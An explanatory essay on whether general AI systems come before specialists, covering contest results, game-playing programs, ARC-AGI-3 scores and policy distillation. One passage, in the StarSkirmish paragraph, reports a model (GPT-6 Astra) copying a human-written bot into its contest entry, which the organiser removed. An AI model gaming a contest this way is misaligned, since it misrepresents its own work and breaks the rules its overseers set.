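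Specialised rules made DENDRAL much faster, and Feigenbaum drew the opposite lesson from Sutton's. Sutton could accept the speed-up, because he grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. But he claims that its benefits later level off and that it even holds back further progress, partly because researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for methods that scale.

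Sutton's essay, however, defends general methods rather than generalist systems. His first example, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was a specialist. He also doesn't recommend training on human writing. He wants agents that can make discoveries for themselves, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed him, describes him as sceptical of language models.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that progress depends on a few things, and one of them is a broad distribution of data. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), he lists it along with computation and the quantity of data. His evidence is OpenAI's step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from fiction, and improvement on that kind of text did not carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei recalls giving such a model a list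 of house sizes and prices. The model continued the list with rough estimates, although it had never seen that exact exercise. GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

### Contest specialists and the generalists that followed

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system with a later general one on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1, a general language model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave o1-ioi further RL on programming and a contest strategy designed by people. The general system, o3, was o1's successor and had no such strategy.

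For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote test inputs, ran the candidates on them and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups with a scoring formula and submitted up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest parts.

Specialisation clearly helped. On CodeForces, a contest website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players, o1 scored 1673. Extra RL on programming raised this to 1807, and the full hand-designed strategy raised it to 2214, better than 98% of competitors. The strategy accounted for about three quarters of o1-ioi's gain over o1. An early version of o3 then scored 2724 without the strategy, improving on o1-ioi by almost as much as o1-ioi had improved on o1.

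| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal at the 2024 IOI required about 360 points. The specialised system, o1-ioi, reached 362.14 only when OpenAI let it make 10,000 submissions per problem. During training, o3 developed its own strategy for checking its work. It would write a slow but simple program for a problem, run it on small cases and compare the answers with those of its faster program. This partly reproduced what people had designed for o1-ioi, much as Sutton would have predicted.

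Both systems faced the same six IOI problems under the same limit of 50 submissions, but much else differed. OpenAI gave o3 more RL training, and the version that took the IOI test had also learned from more recent data. It produced about 1,000 candidates per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. People chose that rule too, though it was much simpler than o1-ioi's. The o1-ioi system competed live, while o3 took the test afterwards. Most importantly, OpenAI did not report results for an o3 with o1-ioi's specialised training and strategy. The comparison therefore shows a new generalist overtaking a specialist made from an older model, but not that generalists beat specialists made from models of the same generation. The improvement from o1 to o1-ioi suggests the opposite.

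At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a general model from Google DeepMind also outscored the company's earlier specialised systems. In 2024 two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 an advanced version of the general model Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

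The two years had different problems, and the later model had another year of progress behind it. It was also not purely a generalist, since Google DeepMind had trained it on mathematical proofs, given it a collection of good solutions and added hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. AlphaProof, meanwhile, included a pretrained language model. A computer could check AlphaProof's formal proofs line by line, whereas human graders had to read Gemini's, and the medal count does not reflect this advantage.

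Researchers have continued to use hand-designed strategies since o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) sampled a large number of solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. They then grouped the solutions by behaviour, ranked them and submitted them using a round-robin rule. With this procedure, which closely resembles o1-ioi's, the model reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IOI. This kind of specialisation changes how people use a model without changing its weights. It seems most useful when a general model can produce the right answer but can't reliably identify it.

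### Skill and generality

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a particular task cannot demonstrate general intelligence. A strong human chess player must have used general abilities to learn the game, since nobody is born knowing chess. But a chess program may owe its strength to its developers' knowledge or to an enormous amount of practice, in which case its rating is little evidence of what else it could learn.

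Chollet ranks systems by how well they handle situations that neither they nor their developers have met. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position doesn't generalise at all. A network that tells new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs generalises locally. Broad generalisation would mean handling a whole category of activity, including surprises. An example would be entering an unfamiliar kitchen and making a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation goes further and covers entirely new kinds of task. In 2019, Chollet found it only in humans and possibly other intelligent species.

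Chollet's argument is a problem for both the accumulation of specialists and broad training. Adding tasks that the developers know about in advance lengthens the list of skills but doesn't test whether the system can acquire a new one. Chollet also counts pretraining among the ways a system can be prepared for a test, so a network trained on most of the internet should get little credit for tasks that the internet covers. On this view, an efficient learner has to come first, and a large pretrained model doesn't become one just by having many skills.

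*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of competing definitions of AGI, finds that Chollet's definition is hard to satisfy by adding training data, but may be too narrow. His ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. A good score might show aptitude for such puzzles more than general intelligence.

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws a distinction more favourable to broad training. He contrasts a task-based approach, in which developers optimise a system for each task it performs, with agents that can understand new tasks with little or no task-specific training. Such an agent may have had any amount of earlier training, as long as little of it was on the task at hand. The number of networks doesn't determine which approach a developer has taken, since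 Gato was a single network but was trained on each of its tasks.

### General models trained one skill at a time

Laboratories appear to follow the task-based approach even when they build general models. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that make RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Some laboratories train separate RL specialists and then combine them into one model. This spending would be hard to explain if broad training made each new skill easy to add.

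Patel objects that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, training them on each piece of software beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a network to do this would be easy. Patel answers that people are valuable because nobody has to set up such training for every small part of their job, then repeat it for the next laboratory because it prepares slides differently.

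He makes the same complaint about robotics. People can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware can evidently do useful work. Yet developers collect data from a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes.

His objection weakens the claim that later skills take little training more than the claim about order, since the models enter these environments after broad pretraining. But the order was attractive because later skills took little training. If each of the 50 skills in the earlier example needed 100,000 examples of its own, on top of the 100,000 for the shared part, separate training would take 10 million examples and joint training 5.1 million. The saving would fall from a factor of 34 to a factor of two.

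One possible reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools. He thinks it fails for most jobs, because so much of what workers know is specific to their company and changes from day to day.

Amodei gave a different reply when Patel put the question to him in their 2026 interview. He said the environments aren't meant to cover every skill, just as pretraining isn't meant to show a model every possible sentence. RL training began with mathematics contests, then spread to programming and many other tasks, and he expects generalisation to increase as the range widens, repeating the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The models' behaviour gives this some support. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy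 observed that models trained on mathematics and programming puzzles spontaneously develop problem-solving strategies, such as breaking a calculation into steps. A strategy like that could also be useful in Excel.

Amodei conceded that it remains unexplained why models need trillions of words, far more than any person hears or reads. He suggested that pretraining lies between human learning and human evolution, because a network, unlike a brain, begins with random weights. He also said that a trained model adapts well to whatever is in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, offers a plainer explanation for the environments: RL works, and learning on the job doesn't yet. That explains the laboratories' spending, but accepting it means accepting much of Patel's argument.

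Tests in environments a model has never practised in would help settle the matter. If Amodei is right, performance there should rise as the number of training environments grows, as it does in Maurer and colleagues' second theorem when new tasks resemble the old ones. If the laboratories are merely accumulating skills, performance should rise mainly in the environments they have paid for. Amodei said Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements. In the robot experiments by Korniak and colleagues, the gains on new objects did not extend to more varied tasks, which gives some support to each side.

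## The record in game-playing programs

Games are a good way to check these arguments because people have written programs to play them since the 1950s, the results are exact, and an unfamiliar game is an easy way to test whether a program can do anything new. The programs have become more general over that time. Developers first wrote a separate program for each game, then found methods that could train a new network for each game, then trained one network on many games. Most recently, they have given unfamiliar games to general language models.

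### One program for each game

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that improved with practice. It scored a position by adding up 16 features, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. It adjusted the weights by playing against itself. The program could swap features in and out from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, but it could not create new ones, so moving it to another game would have meant writing another list.

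Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, loosened this restriction in the early 1990s with TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from its own games. After each move, training shifted the network's previous estimate of who would win towards its new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. An early version that received only the raw position played about as well as the best previous program, which had learned from expert moves. Tesauro then added features that experts considered important. After 1.5 million practice games, a later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

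TD-Gammon's learning rule was not specific to backgammon, but similar attempts at chess and Go in the 1990s were much less successful. One common explanation is that backgammon's dice forced the program to explore a wide variety of positions.

Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, was the most famous program of the period and the least general. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips IBM designed for chess, and judged them by roughly 8,000 features chosen by people. Samuel's program was more general in one respect, because it learned its weights by a method that would also work for other games.

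### Programs that read the rules of a new game

Some researchers thought this was the wrong goal. In 2005 Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford started a yearly competition in general game playing, in which the programs did not know the games in advance. Shortly before each match, the organisers sent every program the rules, written as logical statements in a special language. The program then had a few minutes to prepare and had to play without human help.

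CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won the International General Game Playing Competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It used the game's rules to simulate thousands of games from the current position to the end, with largely random moves. It counted how often each available move led to a win and spent more simulations on the promising ones. This method works for any game whose rules the program is given, and AlphaGo later used a more elaborate version of this search.

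General game-playing programs were generalists of a kind long before neural networks were, since one program could play any game written in the competition's format. But they were weaker than dedicated programs at well-known games. Someone also had to translate each game into logic for them, much as someone had to translate problems for the General Problem Solver. CadiaPlayer carried almost nothing from one game to the next, so it did not get better at new games by playing old ones.

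### One method, a new network for each game

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Its network estimates Q(s,a), the total score a player can expect to gain after taking action a in situation s. The training procedure moves each estimate towards

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′),

where r is the number of points just gained, s′ is the next situation and a′ is any action available there. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less. Once the estimates are good, the program can play by choosing the action with the highest Q.

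DeepMind used the same code and settings to train DQN on all 49 games. On 29 of them, DQN reached more than 75% of a professional human games tester's score. But each game needed a new network, which started from random weights and trained on the equivalent of about 38 days of play. DQN also scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

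AlphaGo, which followed a few months later, combined search with two networks, one that proposed moves and one that estimated who was winning. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from human games, and its input included facts specific to Go, such as whether a stone could escape a particular kind of capture. Over the next four years, DeepMind removed these aids one by one.

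| Program | What it did without | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | A hand-written formula for judging positions | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made Go features | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017–18) | The remaining adjustments for Go | In 1,000 chess games against the engine Stockfish, won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest |
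| MuZero (2019–20) | The rules, when looking ahead | Matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a record on Atari |

AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because its search supplied better moves to learn from. Its single network takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and a prediction v of the final result. The search uses these outputs to explore lines of play, and it ends up giving each move a share n(a) of its attention. When the game is over, with result z, training adjusts the weights to reduce

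(z − v)² − Σ n(a) log p(a).

The squared term trains the network to better predict who will win. The sum over all legal moves brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the next search uses the improved network.

MuZero learned to predict the results of its moves instead of calculating them from the rules, so the same method could handle both Go and Atari. It still received a list of legal moves for the actual position. Each of its networks remained a specialist, like AlphaZero's.

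DeepMind also returned to training on human games when the task got harder. AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players before it practised against versions of itself. It finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, but DeepMind had to train a separate agent for each of the game's three playable races.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

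Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) claims AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. It was published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. "Foom" is the debaters' word for an abrupt rise in one system's abilities. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge about each domain to matter more than a system's architecture, or basic design. DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries and got a stronger program.

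Yudkowsky also argued that if Hanson was right, adapting AI to a new domain should require many components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero had only one network, where its predecessor had two, and it ran on four of Google's specialised chips. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI system improving its own design. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

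Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added another, and he expected more. But programmers solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. One strong program built mainly from one tool was therefore weak evidence about a system that could do most of the work in an economy. He suggested that the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence, though the human brain was arguably the only such system in 2017.

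Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between a general method and a generalist system. Yudkowsky's evidence was about the method, and AlphaZero extended it to chess and shogi within two months, showing that it was even more general than he could have known. Hanson was asking about the breadth of a single system, and AlphaGo Zero played only Go.

### One network for many games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) reports human-level competence on up to 46 Atari games with one network, and notes that DQN had to be trained separately for each game. A few earlier projects had also taught one network several games, either by training it on the games directly or by distilling separate agents into it.

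The 2022 network learned entirely from recordings of DQN agents, each trained on a single game. The recordings included the agents' early, unskilled play as well as their later, skilled play. Copying all of it would have produced a mediocre player, so the network learned to predict both the next action and how many points would follow. During play, it first picked a high but plausible future score, then chose an action consistent with that score. This let it learn from bad games as well as good ones. Gato, published in the same month, also learned to play Atari games from recordings of specialists.

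Google DeepMind's SIMA project moved to three-dimensional commercial games and used people as teachers instead of specialist programs. The agent receives the screen image and an instruction such as "chop down a tree", and operates a keyboard and mouse. In 2024 the company reported that the agent's first version, trained on nine games, outperformed agents trained on only one of them. Agents trained on all the games except one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as agents trained specifically for it. The generalists had more data in total, as in Toyota's robot experiments, but the second comparison is still strong evidence of transfer because those generalists had never practised the game they were tested on.

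*SIMA 2* (2025) starts from Gemini and inherits its knowledge of the world. The paper reports tests in two environments absent from the agent's training, the Viking survival game ASKA and the MineDojo set of Minecraft tasks. The agent beat the first SIMA in both and completed tasks in 26 of 50 task categories. A category counted even if the agent failed some of its tasks, so this isn't a 52% success rate. The paper describes the agent's ability in new worlds as approaching that of a first-time human player, a modest standard because such players also found the tasks difficult.

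These results favour training broadly before specialising. But the two SIMA agents differ in more than their starting model, so the improvement doesn't measure how much Gemini's knowledge contributed.

### Language models in games with no instructions

On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, launched ARC-AGI-3, a harder test made up of new turn-based puzzle games by human designers (ARC Prize, 2026). In *ARC-AGI-3*, Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) write that an agent has to explore each game and work out its goal without instructions, and carry what it learns into later, harder levels.

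The scoring formula rewards learning quickly. For each level, the score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%, and if it needs 100 it gets only 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. People had solved all 135 games, while the best general model scored 0.37%. A low score could therefore mean either that a model failed a game or that it solved it very inefficiently.

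The Decoder also describes a small experiment in which researchers working with Duke University built a harness by hand for one of the games. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The researchers had solved much of the first game for the model when they wrote the harness, and their solution did not transfer.

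General models improved quickly after that. GPT-5.5, from the spring, scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* then predicted from the trend that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. The table gives selected scores with ARC Prize's own harness and with one that uses features from the model's developer.

| Reported | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with the developer's features |
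|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | not reported |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that year's results. Fable 5.2 has the highest score under the standard conditions, which are the right ones for comparing models from different companies.

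The columns differ mostly in how much of the model's earlier work is kept. The standard harness lets a model keep its own notes but discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness preserves that reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) first drew attention to the effect, using a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first of six levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the two settings on. OpenAI claims only a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

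Chollet distinguished between improving a harness and repeating the Duke experiment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. That distinction seems right, because remembering one's reasoning from the previous move is useful in every game.

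The scores would be weaker evidence of general ability if developers had trained their models on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It did well in a game with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

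ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the developer's features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The median is an easier target than the second-best of ten players. Even so, ARC Prize had wrongly expected that models would need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

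Teams also built systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3 and entered them in a separate contest, with open-source code that could run offline. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The runner-up was 1.40 points behind, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Because the contest's conditions were different, these scores don't establish whether purpose-built systems are better than the general models, but they do show that general models no longer have an obvious disadvantage in games of this kind.

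### Chess still belongs to the specialists

Developers have been improving specialist chess programs for decades, and general models remain far behind them. Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. *Deep Research Report* (2026), an online compilation, lists the specialist program Stockfish at 3,653 in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated between 1,100 and 1,150 in tests that year, about the level of a casual player. A gap of 2,500 points would mean that the language model scores less than one point in a million games against Stockfish, but the ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the gap is only a rough estimate.

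*ChessArena* (Liu et al., 2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 language models. None of them beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 models and also counted illegal moves, a sign that a model has lost track of the board. OpenAI's o3, on a low reasoning setting, rated 758 in those tests. An early version of o3 had excelled at programming contests, so a model can be very strong at those and weak at chess.

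These ratings are all for models older than GPT-6 Astra, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly such results can go out of date. Newer models also haven't always been better at chess. The same compilation lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about 1,800. A plausible reason is that this model was built to continue text, and the internet contains many written records of chess games.

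The type of network used in language models doesn't prevent them from playing chess well. DeepMind trained a transformer, the same type of network, to predict Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions, and the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 without search. Liu et al. saw a smaller gain when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on chess. Its play came close to that of much larger reasoning models. A general model could probably play well after enough chess training, but its strength would then come from specialist training.

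Queen, a model released by Princeton researchers in October 2026, contains a specialist chess network taken from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. A small language model receives the network's output and writes down a move with reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports Elo ratings of 2,987 for the chess network, 2,697 for Queen, and 514 for the language model without the network. On these ratings, Queen would score about 16% of the points against the chess network alone.

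The language model had learned to rely on the chess network, so 514 may underestimate what it could have learned without one. But nearly all of Queen's strength evidently stayed in the chess network. Queen can explain its moves in words, which Leela can't, but the combination makes it play somewhat worse than Leela.

### What later systems took from earlier ones

Hanson had proposed judging the question by the complexity of the strongest broad systems. By late 2026 those were language models, which have a fairly simple design that favours Yudkowsky's view. They consist of many layers of the same kind, trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning. Some years after Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented on it that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple design with a lot of computation had beaten more specialised algorithms.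 Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued.

Hanson was right, though, that AlphaGo Zero offered little evidence about how broad systems would develop. Most strikingly, it needed no human knowledge, whereas language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Models from three companies also made large gains on ARC-AGI-3 within nine months, and no one laboratory left the others behind. The speed resembles what Yudkowsky saw in Go, but the spread of gains across companies looks more like the economy Hanson had in mind.

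General methods for learning games appeared before general agents did. DQN was a general method in 2015 and AlphaZero a stronger one by 2017, but single networks that could play dozens of games at a human level only arrived around 2022. CadiaPlayer was an exception, a single program that could play many games as early as 2007. It did this by searching afresh each time, and learned agents took another fifteen years to become comparably broad.

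The later generalists were not built by joining the earlier specialists. DeepMind never merged its chess, shogi and Go networks into a broader player that then learned a fourth game. Specialists that contributed to generalists mostly did so through recordings of their play, as with Gato and the 2022 Atari network. Specialists have also learned from other specialists' output. Recent versions of Stockfish contain a small neural network trained partly on Leela's evaluations. SIMA initially learned from human players, and the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 were first trained on text. Queen did incorporate an entire specialist, but it is still a chess program.

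General models have begun to write specialist programs. ARC Prize reports that in one ARC-AGI-3 setup that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a single game, then added separate programs for combat and for predicting the movements of guards. In StarSkirmish, a contest based on the 1998 game StarCraft: Brood War, language models get an hour to write a program that plays the game. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that Astra downloaded Stardust, a leading program by a human author, and that the organiser removed the copied code. Astra's own program then beat all the other top entries except Pluto, which a person had written.

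## Training one controller from several specialist controllers

Gato and the 2022 Atari network both learned games from recordings of specialists. Developers of robots and computer-operating agents now often build generalists in a similar way. They first train a separate specialist on each task, usually by RL. They then run each specialist many times and record its observations, along with either its actions or the probability it gave to each available action. Next, they train one new network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of all the specialists. Finally, they may continue training the student by RL on all the tasks, which can correct mistakes from the copying stage and sometimes makes the student better than the specialists.

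A student trained on recordings of the three household controllers would need an input that specifies the chore, so the recordings would have to include an instruction or label for each task.

### The distillation loss

When the recordings contain only actions, the student learns to predict each action from what the teacher observed. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Probabilities tell the student more, because a teacher that prefers one action by 51% to 49% is nearly indifferent, while one that prefers it by 99% to 1% is not. To match the probabilities, training usually reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. In a situation s it is

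KL = Σ T(a|s) × ln[T(a|s) ÷ S(a|s)],

where T(a|s) and S(a|s) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. The result is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose the folding specialist sees a crumpled towel and has two possible actions. It grips a corner with probability 0.9 and smooths the towel first with probability 0.1. An untrained student gives these actions 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

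0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.

If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.037. If it overshoots to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence rises again to 0.144, because the student assigns almost no probability to an action the teacher sometimes takes. Training averages the divergence over all recorded situations.

A DQN teacher outputs estimated scores (Q-values) instead of probabilities. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) converted these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(Q ÷ τ), where τ is the temperature. If two actions have Q-values of 5.00 and 4.98, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, from which the student learns almost nothing. A temperature of 0.01 gives 88% and 12%. They chose 0.01 because a single move in an Atari game often changes the expected score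 only slightly, even when it is clearly the right one.

Simpler losses worked less well on the game Breakout. A student trained to match its teacher's Q-values reached 34% of the teacher's score, and one trained to predict only the teacher's best action reached 78%. A student trained with the KL loss reached 95%.

### Copying recordings and querying teachers

A teacher's recordings cover only the situations the teacher gets into. A good folding specialist rarely drops the towel, so its recordings may contain no examples of picking one up off the floor. The student will drop it sooner or later and won't have learned how to pick it up.

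These failures add up faster in longer tasks. Suppose a student makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and never recovers from the first one. It wastes an average of 37 steps in a 100-step task and 114 in a 200-step task. If it could recover from each mistake within three steps, it would waste about 3 steps in the shorter task and 6 in the longer one.

The alternative is to let the student act and record what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reaches. If the student drops the towel, the teacher supplies the right action for a towel on the floor, and that example joins the training data. Stéphane Ross and colleagues published a version of this method, DAgger, in 2011. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, extended it to several teachers with one student. According to their analysis, the student's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of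 the task when the student generates the situations, but with the square of the length when only the teacher does. Their proof that training settles on a solution covers linear models and not deep networks, though in practice they also got the best results by letting the student act. Language model developers use the same idea and call it on-policy distillation.

Querying many teachers takes a lot of computation. In *AdaDexTrack*, Adalibieke, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to follow reference movements, such as picking up a hammer and turning it over. They generated variants of 505 movements from reworded descriptions and trained a specialist for each original movement and its variants. DAgger would have required several rounds in which the student practised in simulation and the specialists labelled every situation it reached. With 500 specialists and ten rounds, for example,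 the student would need 5,000 practice sessions, each with the right specialist loaded. Adalibieke and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation, so they trained the student to copy recordings of successful attempts instead.

Developers can partly make up for the weakness of recordings by choosing them carefully. *UniDex-ViTac* accepted a recording only if the specialist then succeeded in five more attempts from slightly different starting positions. Rusu and colleagues had their teachers make a random move 5% of the time, which took the teachers into a wider range of situations.

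### Early systems, from Atari to football (2015–2024)

Rusu and colleagues compared distillation with joint training on three Atari games. One network trained on all three with DQN averaged 83.5% of the single-game teachers' scores. A distilled network of the same design averaged 116.9%, mostly because it did 50% better than its teacher at Q\*bert. With ten games, joint training did no better than chance on most of them in preliminary tests, while a distilled network four times the size of a teacher averaged 89.3% of the teachers' scores.

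These students were generalists only in a limited sense. Each had a separate output layer for every game, and a label determined which layer was used. In the three-game network, however, the games shared about 90% of the weights.

The distillation step can require little training. *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) combined two StarCraft II policies, one for collecting minerals and one for fighting, and the student needed only about 1% as many training batches as the two policies had. But the ten-game Atari student used 34,000 hours of play. In both cases someone had to train the specialists first, so a fair comparison with joint training has to include that training too.

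In 2017 Yee Whye Teh and colleagues at DeepMind published Distral, a method that trains the teachers and the student at the same time. Each task has its own policy, and a shared policy distils what the task policies have in common. Training also penalises the task policies, again with a KL divergence, for straying from the shared one. If one task policy learns to get through a corridor, the others can benefit while they are still learning. In three-dimensional mazes Distral learned faster than a standard algorithm trained jointly on all the tasks. Because its specialists and generalist develop together, Distral fits neither side of the debate about which should come first.

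Gato used recordings on a much larger scale in 2022. About 85% of its training samples came from control tasks, and the rest came from text and images. For many tasks, Reed and colleagues kept only the attempts that earned at least 80% of the expert's score. Gato got at least halfway from random play to the expert's level on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It had no final stage of RL, so it could not improve on the recordings through practice.

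Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind included that stage when they trained small humanoid robots to play one-on-one football, in a 2024 paper. In simulation, one teacher learned to get up from the ground and another learned to score. Each of the scoring teacher's attempts ended if it fell over, because without this rule it learned to roll towards the ball and knock it into the goal. The student then played full matches against earlier versions of itself. A KL penalty kept it close to the getting-up teacher while it was on the ground and to the scoring teacher while it was upright. The penalty weakened as the student improved.

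On real robots, the resulting policy walked 181% faster than a hand-written controller and took 63% less time to get up. It also learned to block an opponent's shots, probably from the matches, since neither teacher had practised blocking.

### Specialists first or all the tasks at once

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared training specialists first with training a generalist first, using agents that operate computer programs from the screen with a mouse and keyboard. All the agents started from UI-TARS, a model already trained to use computers. For each of five programs, a language model proposed increasingly difficult tasks, the agent attempted them, and another model judged each step. The agent then learned from these judgements by reinforcement learning.

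Sun and colleagues first tried this on all five programs at once. They then trained five specialists, trained a single model on 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts, and gave that model more RL on all the programs. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each version completed.

| Version | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.0 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
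| RL on all programs at once | 36.2 | 39.7 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 30.6 |
| Five separate specialists | 37.7 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| Generalist made from the specialists | 40.5 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |

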